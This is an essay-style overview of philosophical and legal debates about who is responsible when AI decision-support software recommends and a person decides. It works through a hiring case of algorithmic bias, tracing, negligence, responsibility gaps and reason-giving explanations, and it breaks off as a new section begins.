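# Who is responsible when an AI system assesses a case and a person decides

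## How a decision is divided between an AI system and a person

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, summary, classification or recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Engineers built the first ones in the 1960s. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists some now in use: COMPAS, which US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend; VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk of repeated gender-based violence; a Dutch system for detecting fraudulent child benefit claims; and the military systems Lavender and Maven, which recommend targets. Because a person is supposed to make the final decision, that person is the obvious one to blame when it wrongs somebody, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether they deserve the blame.

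### Herbert and April

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) presents an invented case that other writers have since used. Herbert, a human resources manager, decides which applicant will get an important management post. April, a Black woman, is one of the applicants. The case has several versions, and who is responsible depends on the version.

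Three versions of a hiring case divide the decision differently. In the first, no AI is involved. Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, because of her race and gender, and he is plainly to blame. In the second, the company has fully automated its hiring. The software ranks April last and rejects her, perhaps because she is a Black woman, and no person has excluded her. In the third, which is the difficult one, the software recommends excluding April, and Herbert excludes her for that reason. A bias against Black women produced the recommendation, but the system is accredited, Herbert has good grounds for thinking it free of such bias, and it does not explain its output.

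Baum and colleagues also describe a variant in which Herbert and the system disagree. The system ranks April in its top ten but leaves her off its shortlist of three. Herbert has already read those ten applications and put her in his own top three for her work experience, her grades from Yale, her foreign language and her time working abroad. His reasons are good but not conclusive. He can't tell whether the system is biased or faulty, or whether it has detected a pattern he missed, for instance that people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

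The path from April's application to her rejection is a hybrid decision chain, which runs from data, through an AI system's evaluation, to a person's belief, intention and act. In the troublesome version it goes like this:

1. Data: the system takes in April's application, and its model already carries whatever it learned from earlier records.
2. Evaluation: the system compares her with the other applicants.
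3. Output: Herbert receives a recommendation to exclude her, without reasons.
4. Belief: Herbert comes to think that April is not among the strongest candidates.
5. Intention: he decides to turn her down.
6. Act: he rejects the application.
7. Outcome: April loses her chance at the post because of her race and gender.

The bias enters the process before Herbert sees anything. A system may use race directly, or it may give too much weight to stand-ins for race, such as an applicant's college, hobbies or zip code. The training data may misrepresent the population or record the results of a biased social process. Herbert's belief, intention and act may be free of prejudice, but without them April would still be in the running.

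Engineers call Herbert a human in the loop because nothing happens until he decides. A human on the loop learns what the system is about to do and can step in. The operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this role. If a person in this role does nothing, the system acts anyway, and the human stages of the chain may never take place.

Systems also differ in how much of the decision their output covers. Herbert's system recommends excluding April. A risk score is only an estimate, and a judge who receives one must still decide how high a risk is too high and what to weigh against it. So a person can defer to a recommendation about what to do, but can defer to a score or a description only about what is the case. Formally, a score or a description leaves more of the decision with the person, but in practice the difference is small. Once an organisation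 sets a cut-off and treats everyone above it alike, its scores work as recommendations, and a ranked shortlist is already partly a score and partly a recommendation.

### Control and knowledge

*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) starts from two excuses that nearly everyone accepts. The first is "I couldn't help it", as when a kleptomaniac steals from a literally irresistible desire. The second is "I didn't know, and nobody could have expected me to", as when Dan chats to Kevin about Kevin's party and no one has told Dan that it is a surprise. The first excuse reflects the control condition, which requires that a responsible person could guide the action by reasons. The second reflects the knowledge condition, which philosophers call the epistemic condition and which requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow.

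Writers on AI have borrowed heavily from the account of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in a 1998 book. According to Fischer's summary in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" means the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

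To be responsive, the process must be able to recognise reasons and act on them. Fischer demands more of the recognising than of the acting. Both are dispositions, so the test is partly what the same process would have done if the reasons had been different. Ownership depends on a person's history. People make such processes their own as they grow up, by coming to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Kozlovski notes that drugs, manipulation or brainwashing can defeat ownership.

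Fischer contrasts guidance control with regulative control, which is real access to alternatives, meaning that the person could have chosen and done otherwise. He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. An override button gives Herbert an alternative, but it doesn't show that his decision process responded to reasons. If he would have followed the recommendation whatever April's file contained, the button adds nothing to his guidance control. A person who follows a system out of habit may still have guidance control, since Fischer and Tognazzini point out that unreflective habit can itself respond to reasons. A recruiter who usually accepts the ranking but would reject an absurd one seems to be an example.

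For the knowledge condition, Baum and colleagues use the idea that one act can have several descriptions. Suppose someone flicks a switch to turn on the light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour. All three descriptions fit the act, but the person was in a position to know only that the first two did. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but Baum and colleagues argue that he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, and so is not responsible for the discrimination. Because the condition covers what he was in a position to know, careless ignorance is no excuse, and this argument would not clear him if he had ignored complaints about the system or a run of odd rejections.

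### Going back to an earlier choice

Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home with impaired reflexes and runs over a pedestrian. He couldn't help it at the moment of the accident, but hardly anyone would excuse him, because he did have control over whether to get drunk. Under the tracing argument, a person is responsible for an act they did not control if it can be traced to an earlier choice they did control. Fischer and Tognazzini add that it must also have been reasonable to expect Dan to know, when he made that choice, where the drinking was likely to lead.

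In a hybrid decision chain, responsibility can be traced to the earlier choices of people who bought the system, decided how much training its users would get, or set the number of cases a recruiter must clear in a day. Baum and colleagues call this indirect responsibility. They designed the Herbert case so that Herbert himself would not be indirectly responsible, since he was not at fault in trusting an accredited system.

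Philosophers disagree about how much the earlier person must have foreseen. Vargas (2005) argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many cases that seem to call for tracing fail the knowledge condition. In one example, Jeff sets out at fifteen to become a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. As a middle-aged manager, he lays people off with great cruelty, which no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't need to foresee the layoffs, and that it is enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly.

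On that generous standard, tracing reaches far into an organisation. A manager who buys hiring software cannot foresee April's rejection, but can foresee that the software may treat some applicants unfairly. That foresight would not make the purchase blameworthy if the software was fairer than the recruiters it assisted, which weakens the comparison with drunk driving. *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025), an article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, rejects the idea that guilt passes from the earlier act to the later one. It holds that the earlier act is culpable because of the harm it causes. In April's case, any blame would then attach to the purchase rather than the rejection.

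The term "tracing condition" has two meanings. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) uses it for the step from a drunk driver's accident back to the drinking. In the literature on meaningful human control, a design standard for systems made up of people and machines, it requires that at least one person in the chain understand the system and recognise their own responsibility for what it does. An auditor could check for that before anything has gone wrong, whereas the tracing argument starts with a harm and works backwards.

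### What "responsible" can mean

Kozlovski retells the story without any software. April complains that Herbert rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel investigates and concludes that Herbert was responsible. The panel could mean that he is accountable, so it is fair to blame, praise or sanction him for what he did. It could mean that he is answerable, so others can ask him to explain and justify the decision. Or it could mean that the decision is attributable to him, because it expresses his values and shows him to be the sort of person who discriminates.

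The three-way division of responsibility comes from Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he tied each sense in a later book to a different thing we assess in a person: character for attributability, judgment for answerability and regard for others for accountability. Somebody can therefore be responsible in one sense and not in another.

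In a reply, Smith (2012) denies that there are three kinds of moral responsibility and argues that answerability is the only one. In her view, people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, which is why it makes sense to ask someone to justify a decision but not their height. She treats accountability as answerability for breaking a moral obligation to others, and she does not count attributability alone as responsibility.

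The dispute affects what April can ask for. Baum and colleagues think she needs more than someone who can give reasons and express regret. She should also be able to resent somebody and demand amends, so they frame the whole problem as one about accountability. If Smith is right, there is less room for an arrangement that offers only reasons and regret, since anyone who has to justify the discrimination and can't is already open to criticism for it.

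*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes legal liability from moral responsibility, causal responsibility (being a cause of what happened) and role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position). The hiring software is a cause of April's rejection and has a task, but the paper does not count it as morally or legally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person.

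A person or company can be liable for their own fault, for someone else's fault, or without any fault. Negligence is an example of the first, where someone fails to meet the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job. In the second case, an employer often has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For liability without fault, Baum and colleagues give the example of a car's registered keeper, who is strictly liable for damage arising from its operation. So a court could order a company to compensate April although no one deserves moral blame for what happened to her.

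### Machines that act by themselves

The worry about responsibility began with machines that leave no decision to a person. Matthias observed in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an operating manual normally transfers control from manufacturer to user. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning in use no longer fits this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this. In a responsibility gap like this one, it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias mostly treats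 moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it need be, because strict liability could assign legal responsibility even if nobody had control.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes the same kind of argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Its programmers could not predict or control the choice, and may have warned the buyers that such things could happen. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

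Matthias and Sparrow both consider having a person check or approve the machine's decisions. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias calls checking by a human expert the "trivial solution" and dismisses it because the software was meant for places without an expert. If every machine could have an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. That last claim no longer holds, since courts, police forces and armies now use systems designed to assist a human decision-maker. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his dilemma for a while, but expects the speed of combat to force the human out of the decision.

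Herbert sees the output before anything happens and then acts on it, so he is a candidate for responsibility. But it is unclear whether he has enough control and knowledge to be responsible. Sparrow had already noticed this problem in the case of a fighter pilot. Software interprets the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons, marked as friend or foe, with the threat level and likely path of each. The display doesn't recommend an action, and the pilot decides to fire. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong, but leaves the question open.

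## The view that the person who decides is responsible

The obvious answer to Sparrow's question is that the pilot is responsible for what he did, because he knew that radar software makes mistakes and chose to fire anyway. Several philosophers defend similar answers, mostly with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in mind, where no person makes the final decision. If their arguments work in those cases, they should work better for Herbert, who reads a recommendation and acts on it himself.

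Critics of the argument that AI creates responsibility gaps make different claims. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, in their 2018 chapter *Technologically blurred accountability?*, defend what the subtitle calls "the robustness of our everyday conceptual scheme". Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, lists them among those who deny that such gaps arise. According to *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), they make the slightly weaker claim that negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Königs himself doesn't rule gaps out, but he thinks that those who believe in them have never said exactly when they occur. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues only that lack of control would not produce a gap.

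Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a responsibility gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. His position only partly supports blaming Herbert, since he has also argued that AI systems can themselves be blameworthy in the answerability sense, as Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) report in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*.

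In its most defensible form, the view holds that Herbert is to blame whenever he was careless or meant harm, and that otherwise either someone else is to blame or the harm was an accident.

### Using an instrument

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) grants that some AI systems are agents of a modest kind, which pursue goals under the supervision of someone who can stop them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had concluded that people and such machines act together, so a theory of responsibility for joint action should apply. Köhler thinks a police attack dog is the better model. The dog also acts by itself, and its handler can't be sure it won't bite the wrong person, but nobody infers that the handler isn't responsible for what it does.

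Whoever trains and sells the dog must prepare it properly for the job, make sure a user can control it, and warn buyers of the risks. The handler must know those risks, protect bystanders, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. If something goes wrong because one of them neglected these duties, that person is responsible. Köhler expects the duties to be stricter for AI, since designers and users have more control over software than over a dog.

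This argument doesn't depend on whether the instrument is an agent. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an erratic machine if each has a five percent chance of injuring a bystander. The argument can therefore apply to software that ranks job applicants, which is hardly an agent at all. But the dog itself does the biting, whereas Herbert's software only changes what he believes. This gives Herbert more control over the act than the dog's handler has, but it also makes the software's fault part of his own reasons for acting, where he may have trouble seeing it.

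Himmelreich gives a stricter account of the control involved. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

1. if they gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation;
2. if they did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of those situations.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether anyone in the region faces the risk of being bombed, but not whether the drone bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in similar situations it would have picked another target or none. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to satisfy the control condition for responsibility. He compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies,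 but nobody would excuse him for that.

Herbert does better than the commander on this test because he controls the particular outcome, which is whether April is rejected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may weaken this control in practice. But whether the rejection is also discrimination depends on how the software arrived at its recommendation. Herbert has only the commander's kind of control over that, since he decides whether to run the risk.

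So the argument from control establishes less than April needs. Baum and colleagues don't deny that Herbert controls the rejection, but they excuse him because he was in no position to know what else he was doing. Himmelreich's conclusion is also modest. In one of his examples, a commander orders a dangerous mountain rescue, and both the injured climber and a ranger die. The commander may have done nothing blameworthy, but still has to answer for taking the risk and may owe an apology. By the same reasoning, Herbert owes April an explanation even if he was careful. Whether she may also resent him depends on what he knew and what he should have found out.

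### Careless reliance

People are morally negligent when they fail to take reasonable care over a risk they should have noticed, and reckless when they know a risk is high and go ahead anyway. (Courts apply their own tests of negligence.) Königs describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate what might go wrong. It injures bystanders. She could neither control nor predict what it did, but she is plainly to blame because she should have done more to find and reduce the risks. She would be even more to blame if she had known the risk was high. Königs concludes that any plausible account of responsibility gaps must exclude harms caused by carelessness or malice.

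This settles some versions of Herbert's case quickly. Suppose colleagues have warned him that the software keeps dropping strong Black candidates, and he has seen several such shortlists himself. He excludes April anyway because the post needs filling. In this version Herbert is reckless, even though he feels no prejudice and the software is too complicated for him to understand, because he had enough evidence that its shortlists were unreliable.

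Now suppose there were no warnings, but Herbert never asked how the software had been tested. He looks negligent, though that depends on how much a human resources manager should ask. Köhler leaves the exact content of a user's duties to further research. Himmelreich suggests that the standard is higher when the stakes are higher, and when someone's role involves making decisions that affect others. Herbert is filling an important post, and his decision affects the prospects of people who can't inspect the software themselves, so he should at least have asked whether anyone had checked it for racial bias, though he needn't have done the statistical analysis himself.

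Suppose that if Herbert had asked, the vendor would have told him, falsely, that the software had passed such a check. April would then have lost her chance either way. It seems right to blame Herbert for not asking, but less clear that he is to blame for the discrimination. Himmelreich can deal with this more easily than Köhler, because he holds the commander responsible for taking a risk and not for the particular harm that follows. Herbert did take a risk without looking into it, whatever the vendor would have said, but April's complaint is about the discrimination.

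Some philosophers doubt that negligence deserves blame. Königs reports that John Danaher thinks mere negligence is not enough for retributive blame, and that others worry about blaming people for something that never crossed their mind. Königs replies that if these doubts excuse anyone, they also excuse people who use ordinary machines carelessly, so the problem is not specific to AI. This reply fits Oimann and Tollon's wider claim, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, that the debate about responsibility gaps maps onto much older debates about responsibility.

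Königs then presents a dilemma for those who believe in gaps. If they say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, their claim is very hard to believe. If they say that it excuses only careful people, they have to describe some careful conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Königs is asking about systems that act by themselves, so for Herbert's case the challenge becomes to say what a software recommendation would excuse that a misleading reference letter would not.

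### The choice to trust the system

Suppose Herbert asked the vendor for the test results, and the vendor assured him that the software treated racial groups alike. The assurance was false, but he had no reason to doubt it. This would be his best defence, because he could not have known the assurance was false when he rejected April.

The tracing argument is meant for people who lack an ordinary condition of responsibility when they act. Shabo describes the typical case as one where seriously impaired judgment would otherwise exempt the person from blame. Herbert's judgment is not impaired, but he lacks information, so the earlier choice would have to explain why he lacks it. The Herbert who never asked made such a choice when he skipped the inquiry. The argument is needed most for the Herbert with the false assurance. He also made an earlier choice, to trust the system, but he made it carefully.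 Tracing can only connect a later harm to an earlier fault, so it helps least in his case.

It may still lead to somebody else, such as an executive who bought the software on the strength of a sales presentation. Here Vargas's objection applies, that the later harm was often not foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. As Fischer and Tognazzini set out the puzzle, a troublesome case must meet three conditions:

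- the person is responsible for the outcome;
- the person lacked control when acting;
- there was no suitable earlier time at which the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome.

Vargas thinks such cases leave only unwelcome options: giving up tracing, revising the knowledge condition, or accepting that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Fischer and Tognazzini deny that any of his cases meets all three conditions. They doubt that Jeff, the manager who made himself a jerk at fifteen, lacked control when he laid people off cruelly, because we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can refrain from acting like one. And if he did lack control, they say, he only needed to foresee the outcome in broad terms to be responsible for it. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a closer look at the knowledge condition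 makes tracing much less problematic.

The result of the executive's purchase can also be described more or less specifically. No buyer could foresee April's own rejection, though any buyer could foresee that some applicants would be treated unfairly. A buyer who knows that the software learned from past hiring decisions could foresee something between the two, that recruiters would turn away some good applicants because of race.

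Vargas anticipated the move to broader descriptions and changed his example so that the young Jeff thinks he is becoming cool and doesn't see the bad side of it. A company that buys hiring software to make its hiring fairer is in a similar position. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should have expected to treat people badly, whatever he called his new character. That is persuasive about Jeff, because being a jerk mostly consists of treating people badly, but buying hiring software has no such connection with discrimination.

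A company that relies on its recruiters alone can also foresee some unfair treatment, so foresight this general can't distinguish a blameworthy purchase from a blameless one. That depends on whether the buyer took reasonable care, which is again the question of negligence. Matt King has argued for a more general version of this point. According to Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, King thinks recklessness or negligence can fully explain the person's responsibility in tracing cases. This seems right at least for decision-support systems. Tracing helps an investigator find the earlier choices worth examining, but the standard of care determines whether those choices were wrong.

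### Errors that nobody foresaw

The assurance may have been false because the vendor lied or never ran the tests. If so, the vendor broke the duties that Köhler assigns to those who make and sell instruments, and is to blame. There is then no responsibility gap, but the person who decided is not responsible. A defender of the view can accept this only by admitting that "look to whoever decided" is a first guess.

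The case is harder if the vendor tested the software honestly and the tests missed the bias. People who believe in responsibility gaps expect this to happen often, because they argue that a learning system's outputs are unpredictable in principle, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee what kind of mistake it will make. If they are right, it is hard to see how Herbert could guard against a mistake that the software's engineers could not have described.

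Köhler replies that "unpredictable" can mean two things. Sometimes nobody can predict at all what the system will do. This is harmless in a chess engine, since no move can hurt anyone, but sending out an armed robot that unpredictable would be reckless, and whoever sent it would be to blame for that reason. More often, the system is reliable but nobody can completely rule out a harmful result. The same is true of a well-trained dog, and a handler who knows of the risk is often responsible if the dog attacks someone.

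Himmelreich also thinks a commander can foresee enough to be responsible. No soldier or machine is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and armies test weapons and tell commanders their malfunction rates. He points out that Sparrow conceded part of this. Sparrow wrote that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that its actions were not always predictable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the commanding officer would remain responsible.

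The reply refutes the claim that nobody could have expected any error, but it is less useful as guidance for Herbert, because knowing that some error may occur doesn't tell him what to look for. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, explain that the programmers of a machine-learning system can measure only whether it correctly classifies cases whose answers they already know. In hiring, those answers may be past decisions, in which case software that has copied an old prejudice would score well for agreeing with them. Testers know to check separately for racial bias, but they can't test for an unfair pattern that nobody has thought of.

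The risk of harm also grows with repeated use. If each use carries Köhler's five percent risk, independently of the others, one use will probably do no harm, but the chance of at least one harm over a hundred uses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. An executive who adopts software for thousands of applications can be almost sure that somebody will be wronged, even if the error rate is much lower. Herbert can foresee only a small chance that April is being wronged in the case before him. The argument from foreseeable risk therefore applies more strongly to the executive than to Herbert. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a particular harm can be and still fall within the risk that a commander controls.

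Köhler accepts that sometimes neither the users nor the designers are responsible, because the risk was low, the harm was not very bad and everyone took proper care. He calls these cases accidents, for which nobody is to blame, and thinks no responsibility is missing. Königs is willing to call some such cases responsibility gaps, but argues that they would do little damage because they could arise only when people had been careful. Careless people would still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

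This is partly a disagreement about definitions. As Königs reports, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer count something as a gap only if it would be appropriate to hold somebody responsible, so a blameless accident can't be one. On Himmelreich's definition, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. If a human assistant had drawn up Herbert's shortlist and left April off it because of her race, the assistant would be to blame. April would then have somebody to resent, which she doesn't when software draws up the list.

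Königs objects that this comparison depends too much on which human assistant one imagines. A prejudiced assistant would be to blame for leaving April off the list, but an honest one who relied on misleading records, with no reason to doubt them, would not be. Software that learned its bias from such records is at least as similar to the honest assistant as to the prejudiced one.

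## The view that a gap remains even when a person decides

Köhler would call April's rejection an accident if everyone had taken proper care, but Baum and colleagues think it differs from an accident. They compare April with Berta, an invented victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built, sold and used the software that harmed April, so it seems April should be able to hold somebody to account. They also argue that having someone responsible is useful in practice, because a manager who can expect blame for a discriminatory rejection will take more care to avoid one.

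These considerations are reasons to organise hiring so that somebody will be responsible when it goes wrong, but they don't show that anybody is to blame for what happened to April. According to Baum and colleagues, often nobody is responsible when fully automated hiring goes wrong. Developers and buyers can't foresee every biased output, and they may have done nothing wrong if the software is the least biased that anyone could have built. So the company should leave the final decision to a person. But Baum and colleagues argue that this person often won't be responsible either unless the software explains its recommendations.

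### What Herbert is in a position to know

Their argument about Herbert goes like this:

1. A person is directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the descriptions that matter. (Direct responsibility doesn't depend on an earlier fault.)
2. April's complaint is that Herbert discriminated against her, so "discriminating against April" is a description that matters, as well as "rejecting April".
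3. A bias in the software makes the rejection discriminatory. Herbert can't see this bias, because the software gives no reasons.
4. He has good grounds for believing that there is no such bias, because the software is accredited.
5. So he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating, and is not directly responsible for doing so.
6. Since he is not at fault for his ignorance, he is not indirectly responsible either.

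Himmelreich could object that this leaves out a description of Herbert's act, since Herbert may know he is taking a small risk of discriminating against April. But Herbert is to blame for that only if the risk was unreasonable, and in this version it wasn't. Herbert therefore has this excuse only if he was careful.

The more often accredited software is biased, the more real managers are in the careful Herbert's position. Eva Schmidt, one of the four philosophers behind the argument, points out in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* that a bias may appear only for a combination of traits, such as race and gender. Software could be fair on average to women and to Black applicants but unfair to Black women.

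Tests can also miss a bias because they are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed hardly any bias in a simple setting, but when realistic details were added, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top ten percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favoured Black and female applicants, so April would have gained from them, but an accreditor who used only the simple test would have passed these models.

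Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* that race and gender affected how models internally represented a user's competence, even where tests of their outputs showed no disparity. They could change a model's outputs by altering these representations, but that doesn't show how often the hidden associations affect ordinary decisions.

Findings like these support Herbert's excuse for now, since they show that a bias can survive honest testing. But the excuse will weaken once a human resources manager can be expected to know about them, because accreditation alone will then no longer be good grounds for trust.

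### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues think Herbert is in an even worse position when he has put April in his own top three and the system has not. He can't tell whether he or the system is right, so keeping her or dropping her would be equally arbitrary. He can't even guide the decision by his own goals. If he secretly wanted to damage the company by appointing someone unsuitable, he still couldn't tell which choice would do it.

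They argue that this creates a dilemma for systems that give no reasons. If the recommendation matches what the person would have done anyway, it was pointless. If it differs and the person's own reasons are inconclusive, the person lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires.

Both halves of the dilemma are too strong. Agreement is useful because it is evidence that the shared judgment is correct. Suppose Herbert and the system each judge 80 percent of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, which is the situation Baum and colleagues have in mind. But if the system judges 90 percent of applicants correctly and Herbert still judges 80 percent correctly, the system is right in 69 percent of the disagreements (0.18 out of 0.26), and Herbert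 has a reason to defer to it.

Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a known track record would reduce the problem, but they reply that the person's and the system's records may be equally good, and that a record can be hard to establish in a task like finding the best applicant. That reply is fair for hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Even so, Herbert learns from the disagreement that one of the two assessments of April is mistaken, and that bias is a possible cause. He could reread her file, question the vendor, or ask to interview four people instead of three. If he drops her without doing any of this, he looks careless, so the disagreement may make him more responsible.

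### Explanations that give reasons

As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose software that gives reasons for its recommendations, as a human expert would. They mean motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, whether or not these are true or good. For example, someone may eat spinach for its iron, although spinach is not a good source of iron. In their loose sense, a system's reasons are the pieces of information that helped determine its output. They don't suppose that the software is aware of these reasons.

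An explanation of this kind would let Herbert work out what he and the system disagree about:

- In a disagreement of fact, they have different information. Herbert may believe that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants, while the system's data show that she has less. He can check which is true.
- In a disagreement of relation, they have the same information but it counts differently. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives April no credit for Yale and counts the bribe against her. Herbert, who in this version has low moral standards, also gives her no credit for Yale, but he counts the bribe in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

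Because one fact can count in several ways, the explanation has to state the role and weight of each important fact. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, but it leaves out these roles and weights. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe merely cancelled the value of her degree or also counted against her.

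Reasons would also help him notice discrimination. If the software had used April's race directly, the explanation would include it. If it had used stand-ins for race, he might notice one, such as her historically Black college, and check how the system ranks otherwise similar applicants. If he still rejected April, he would know enough to be to blame for it.

Kozlovski also argues that good reasons often fail to settle a choice, and doubts that a short list of weighted reasons is always available. If thousands of variables each contribute a little to a recommendation, picking out a few may mislead. Exact weights may also impose a structure that the decision doesn't have.

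Baum and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that explanations of human actions simplify too, and that engineers can build a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants, then infer the reasons from that model. Such a model may be a good guide to how the system generally behaves in cases like April's, but the reasons inferred from it may not be the ones that produced her ranking.

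### Whose values the decision carries

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes a gap that could remain even if the software made no mistakes. His example is Susan, a recruiter. If she read all the applications herself, she would aim for gender balance and diversity, sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first, and favour a good work ethic while being wary of workaholics. To save time, she has software rank the applications. She has a good general understanding of it but doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education, or what difference a declared commitment to diversity makes. If she follows its ranking, her decision depends on weightings she has never considered.

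Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when values built into a tool significantly influence a decision and the person using the tool hasn't endorsed them. Susan may still be accountable, for example if she used the tool carelessly. But the decision is less hers because it doesn't express her judgment of what makes a good employee. The gap would remain even if the software happened to weigh everything as she does, since she would have to know this to endorse it.

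One way to close the gap is to show users which values are built into the software. Explanations can do some of this, but users have to interpret them. For example, a heat map marks the parts of a medical image that most affected the output, but the doctor still has to judge whether those parts should have mattered. And if Susan learns that she disagrees with the weightings, that alone doesn't make the ranking her own.

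Software could instead let users set the weightings themselves. Zeiser recognises that this is difficult for some systems. One system recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other physicians would have chosen, and it is hard to say which values lie behind those past choices. Adjustable weightings would also let a prejudiced recruiter build her prejudice into the ranking, which would make it clear whose decision it was but leave April no better off.

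Developers could also restrict software to describing a case without recommending anything. A system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor and patient would then decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser thinks this avoids the most obvious problem but points out that descriptions depend on value choices too. Developers have to decide what to measure, how to sample the data and which standard of fairness to apply, if any.

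The label "potentially cancerous" involves such a choice. Suppose the developers think that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless mole. They should flag every mole with a probability of cancer above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If they think it is only five times as bad, the cut-off rises to 1/6, or about 17 percent. A mole with a 10 percent probability would get the label under the first cut-off but not the second, although the medical facts are the same. A system could report the probability and leave the cut-off to the doctor, but even a risk score depends on a choice about what to predict. A score for the risk of reoffending may actually measure the risk of another arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol.

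Zeiser treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open which decisions need it, so it is unclear how much it matters if a decision carries someone else's values. Judges sometimes pass sentence under laws they dislike, and those sentences are still valid. But a judge can read the law, and a legislature adopted it, whereas Susan can't read the system's weightings, and possibly nobody chose them. If Smith is right that attributability alone is not responsibility, then Susan's case lacks an author, and calling this a responsibility gap is misleading.

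It can also be hard to establish when the person decided. According to Zeiser, Crompton argued in *The decision-point-dilemma* (2021) that decision support makes it difficult to identify purely human points of decision. Crompton also questioned whether it is appropriate to blame users whose psychological biases incline them to rely too much on a system. It is easy to tell when Herbert clicks "reject", but if he stopped thinking about April as soon as he saw the recommendation, the outcome was settled before he clicked. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, suggest that a physician who works with a highly accurate system may come to trust herself less, in which case its ranking would affect her reasoning as well as her conclusion.

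A "purely human" decision is too much to ask for, since colleagues influence each other's decisions all the time without taking them over. The order of events seems more important. If Herbert reads the ten applications before he sees the shortlist, he forms his own judgment, which an investigator can compare with his final decision. But perhaps nobody, including Herbert, can say what he would have thought without the recommendation if he sees it first.

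### Experts and laboratory tests

Doctors act on blood tests they couldn't carry out themselves, and managers act on references they can't check. If Herbert's ignorance excuses him, it seems theirs should excuse them too. Applied to Herbert, Königs's challenge was to name something that a software recommendation would excuse but a misleading reference letter would not.

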